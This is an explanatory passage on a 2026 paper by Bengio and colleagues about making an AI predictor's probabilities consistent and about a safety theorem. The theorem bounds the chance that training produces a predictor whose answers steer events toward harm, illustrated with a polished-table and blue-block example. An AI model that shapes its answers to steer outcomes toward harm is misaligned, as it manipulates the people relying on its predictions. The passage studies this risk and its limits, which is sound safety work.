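Training is meant to make the predictor's probabilities consistent. *Latent Coherence* (2026) explains that a direct answer should equal the average of the answers under each possible explanation, weighted by the explanations' probabilities. If the table has a 0.5 probability of being polished, and the blue block passes 60 with probability 0.5 on a polished table and 0.2 on an unpolished one, the direct answer should be 0.35. Checking for consistency can expose errors, but a predictor with the wrong causal graph can still be perfectly consistent.

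The main safety theorem addresses a different danger, that training might produce a predictor whose answers systematically steer events towards harm. It bounds the probability of this by the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share, before training, that dangerous predictors make up at any level of training loss, and the second is the factor by which training can increase that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that both are small, because such steering requires many coordinated errors and training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers. They do not calculate either number for a real system.

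This guarantee does not require an identified world model, nor does it establish that the world model is right. It holds relative to the posterior, and Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude harm from honest mistakes due to missing data. If nothing in the data revealed that somebody had polished the table, a predictor that matched the posterior could report that the glass was safe, and the blue block could still slide far enough to hit it.
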